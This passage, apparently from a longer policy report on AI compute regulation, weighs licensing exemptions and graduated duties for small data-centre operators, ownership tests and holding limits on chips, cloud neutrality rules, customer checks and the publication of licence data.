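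Frequent reviews have a drawback too, because a company financing a data centre wants to know the rules several years in advance. The government could fix a formula instead of a dollar amount. For example, it could exempt the smallest operators that together account for up to 2% of spending, and announce the resulting threshold each January. Operators would then know the threshold for the coming year, though they could not predict it much further ahead.

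### Lowering the burden on small operators

The table shows the share of each operator's spending that four versions of the licence would take. In the version with graduated duties, the smallest operator registers at a cost of $50,000, the $100 million operator files a yearly report at a cost of $1 million, and the two largest need the full licence. The scaled fee is based on the assumption that $2 million of the original $10 million goes to the regulator and $8 million pays for the operator's own compliance work.

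| Yearly spending | Same licence for all | Exemption below $150 million | Graduated duties | Scaled fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.15% |
| $1 billion | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.9% |
| $100 million | 10% | 0% | 1% | 8% |
| $20 million | 50% | 0% | 0.25% | 40% |

Graduated duties cost small operators slightly more than an exemption, but they let the regulator learn who those operators are and what they do. A company's costs also rise in several smaller steps as it grows, instead of one large step. However, the regulator has to write and enforce several sets of duties, and a growing company has to learn a new set each time it enters a higher tier.

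Scaling the fee to spending helps much less in this example, because most of the cost is the operator's own work. It would suit a rule under which the fee is the main expense. Scaling the fee also means the largest operator provides about 90% of the regulator's income, and a regulator that depends so heavily on one company may hesitate to anger it. Paying the regulator from general taxes would avoid this.

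Shared audits reduce compliance work. If 50 companies rent space in one data centre, a single $5 million audit of its guards, chips and networks costs each of them $100,000. However, an audit of the building does not test the models that tenants train there, and a mistake by the auditor affects all 50 companies.

Who chooses and pays the auditor matters at least as much as what the audit costs. Gupta and Reddie warn that industry-funded safety benchmarks can become "transparency theater", in which established companies grade themselves. Garrido-Merchán draws on the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who found that in long-lasting community schemes for managing fisheries and irrigation systems, the monitors tended to be users or to answer to them. Tenants of a shared data centre could similarly elect the body that appoints the auditor, with one vote each regardless of how many chips they rent.

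A deadline for decisions protects companies that cannot afford to wait. For the Malaysian operator, a 60-day limit would have cut the $3.5 million in interest to about $1.2 million. If a missed deadline counts as approval, however, officials running short of time may refuse any application they have doubts about. If it counts as refusal, the applicant gains little more than an earlier answer.

A better arrangement might be to pass overdue applications to a senior official, who would have to decide within two more weeks and give reasons. The regulator would need more staff to meet the deadline, and it could not hurry a foreign government whose assurances it needed.

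### Limiting what the largest holders control

Exemptions and holding limits both need a test for common ownership, or large companies can split themselves into small ones. One example is the US "Affiliates Rule", which extends the restrictions on blacklisted companies to any company that they own at least 50% of, alone or together. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025) reports that the rule took effect in September 2025 and that the Bureau of Industry and Security suspended it in November, after trade negotiations with China.

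A 50% ownership test leaves open the loophole that Icelandic fishing companies use when they buy 49% of each other. Lowering the threshold to 20% would close most of that loophole, but many ordinary investments would then also count as links between companies. A start-up that sold a fifth of its shares to Amazon could lose its exemption even though Amazon did not control it.

Exemptions and limits on holdings call for different tests. The regulator could ask whether a larger company controls an applicant for an exemption, and could count chips in proportion to ownership when applying a limit. Under proportional counting, an Icelandic company that held 12% of the quota and owned 49% of another company with 12% would have 17.9%, well above the limit. Both tests require companies to trace their owners, which is expensive when investment funds hold shares through several countries.

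*LLM Harms* reports that antitrust scholars have proposed "compute quotas" inspired by the US spectrum cap. Unlike a lighter licence, a holding limit acts directly on the largest companies, though its effects depend on the form of the cap. Enforcing it would also require better records than governments have now. The Federal Communications Commission issued every spectrum licence, so it could find out what each carrier held. AI chips have no comparable public register, so a company just over a 25% limit could dispute the figures for both its own holdings and the national total.

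A holding limit could also reduce access for companies that rent computing power, if it stopped a large cloud company from building a data centre for thousands of small customers. A limit on buying rivals would carry less of this risk, because the largest holder could still grow by building new capacity but not by taking over the $100 million operator. The spectrum cap restrained mergers in roughly this way. A limit on buying rivals would not reduce the advantage the largest holder already has.

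Reserving part of a quota for small buyers helps them when a rule limits the total supply of chips. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, companies without approved status would have been in a race for their country's quota, according to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025). If the United States had reserved a fifth of each quota, about 10,000 H100s, for buyers of 500 chips or fewer, at least 20 small buyers could have obtained chips even if one large company had taken the rest.

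Reserved chips are wasted if nobody buys them. India's unused chips show that small users may lack money, staff or suitable projects, which a right to buy doesn't provide. The regulator could release whatever remained of the reserve every six months, so large buyers would have to wait but the chips would not stay idle. The regulator would also need the ownership test, since a telecoms company could otherwise set up 20 small buyers of its own.

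### Fair terms for companies that rent

None of these limits helps a start-up that a cloud company refuses to serve. Ramzanali proposes neutrality rules that would require cloud companies to serve all customers on reasonable terms, treat them equally, publish prices, and explain any refusal of service. The rules would also ban charges for moving data to a competitor and discounts for customers that commit to spending a set amount. The United States has applied similar rules to railways and telephone lines, though courts blocked an attempt to extend them to broadband.

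Banning discounts for long commitments would bring a start-up's price closer to what a large developer pays. However, a cloud company can more easily finance a new data centre if a customer has promised to use it for years. Without such promises it might build less, and everyone would compete for fewer chips. A compromise would be to let cloud companies offer discounts that reflect their actual savings, provided any customer can have the same terms. This would still favour customers large enough to make the commitment.

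Ramzanali's preferred remedy is to make Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell their cloud businesses. A separate cloud company would have no AI products to favour. But it would still own most of the same chips, so the sale would do much more to change the terms on which others use compute than to reduce the concentration of ownership. Meyers and Bourreau are wary of such general measures. They argue that companies which own several stages of production can sometimes restrict competition, but can also lower prices and spread new services, so authorities should examine each case.

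A duty to serve everyone also conflicts with security rules that hold suppliers responsible for their customers. Under the November 2026 rule on remote access, a data centre has good reason to refuse customers whose ownership it cannot easily check, probably including small foreign start-ups. The government could resolve this by publishing a fixed list of checks. A cloud company that completed them would have to accept the customer and would face no penalty if the customer had deceived it.

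Those checks should be light for small users. Heim and colleagues suggest limiting customer checks for AI training to direct buyers of large amounts of cloud compute. A cloud company could identify these buyers from records it already has, such as chip types and hours of use. A student who rents eight chips for a weekend would then face no check. A restricted company could still avoid the checks by renting through many small accounts, so the cloud company would also have to look for accounts that act together.

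### Publishing licence data

A regulator could publish its approvals, refusals and waiting times by size of applicant at very little cost, because it already has the records. If large and small buyers had the same approval rate, but large buyers waited 30 days and small buyers waited 150, the approval rate alone would miss most of the small buyers' disadvantage. The figures should also include withdrawn applications, because a small company may give up before it is refused.

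The main objection is confidentiality. In the four-operator example, every size group has only one member, so the figures would reveal each company's plans to its competitors. The regulator could combine groups until each had at least five applicants, or publish the figures a year late. Late figures are less useful to an applicant trying to estimate its wait, but they are good enough for reviewing the rule.

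Heim and colleagues recommend safeguards such as public reports, a chance to comment on proposed rules, and appeals to a court. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued its January 2026 rule without advance notice or public comment, and the comment period for the November rule began only when that rule took effect. Small companies rarely have lobbyists who hear of a rule early, so this probably hurts them more than it hurts large companies.

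Some of the options work badly alone. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) argues that adopting only part of a set of reforms can be worse than adopting none, because companies adapt to the part in force. In one example, a government funds public compute for running AI models but doesn't require the models to be open for anyone to download. Whoever runs the public facility then becomes the new gatekeeper, deciding who may use the models. The argument is theoretical, but the same problem could affect a reserved quota without an ownership test.
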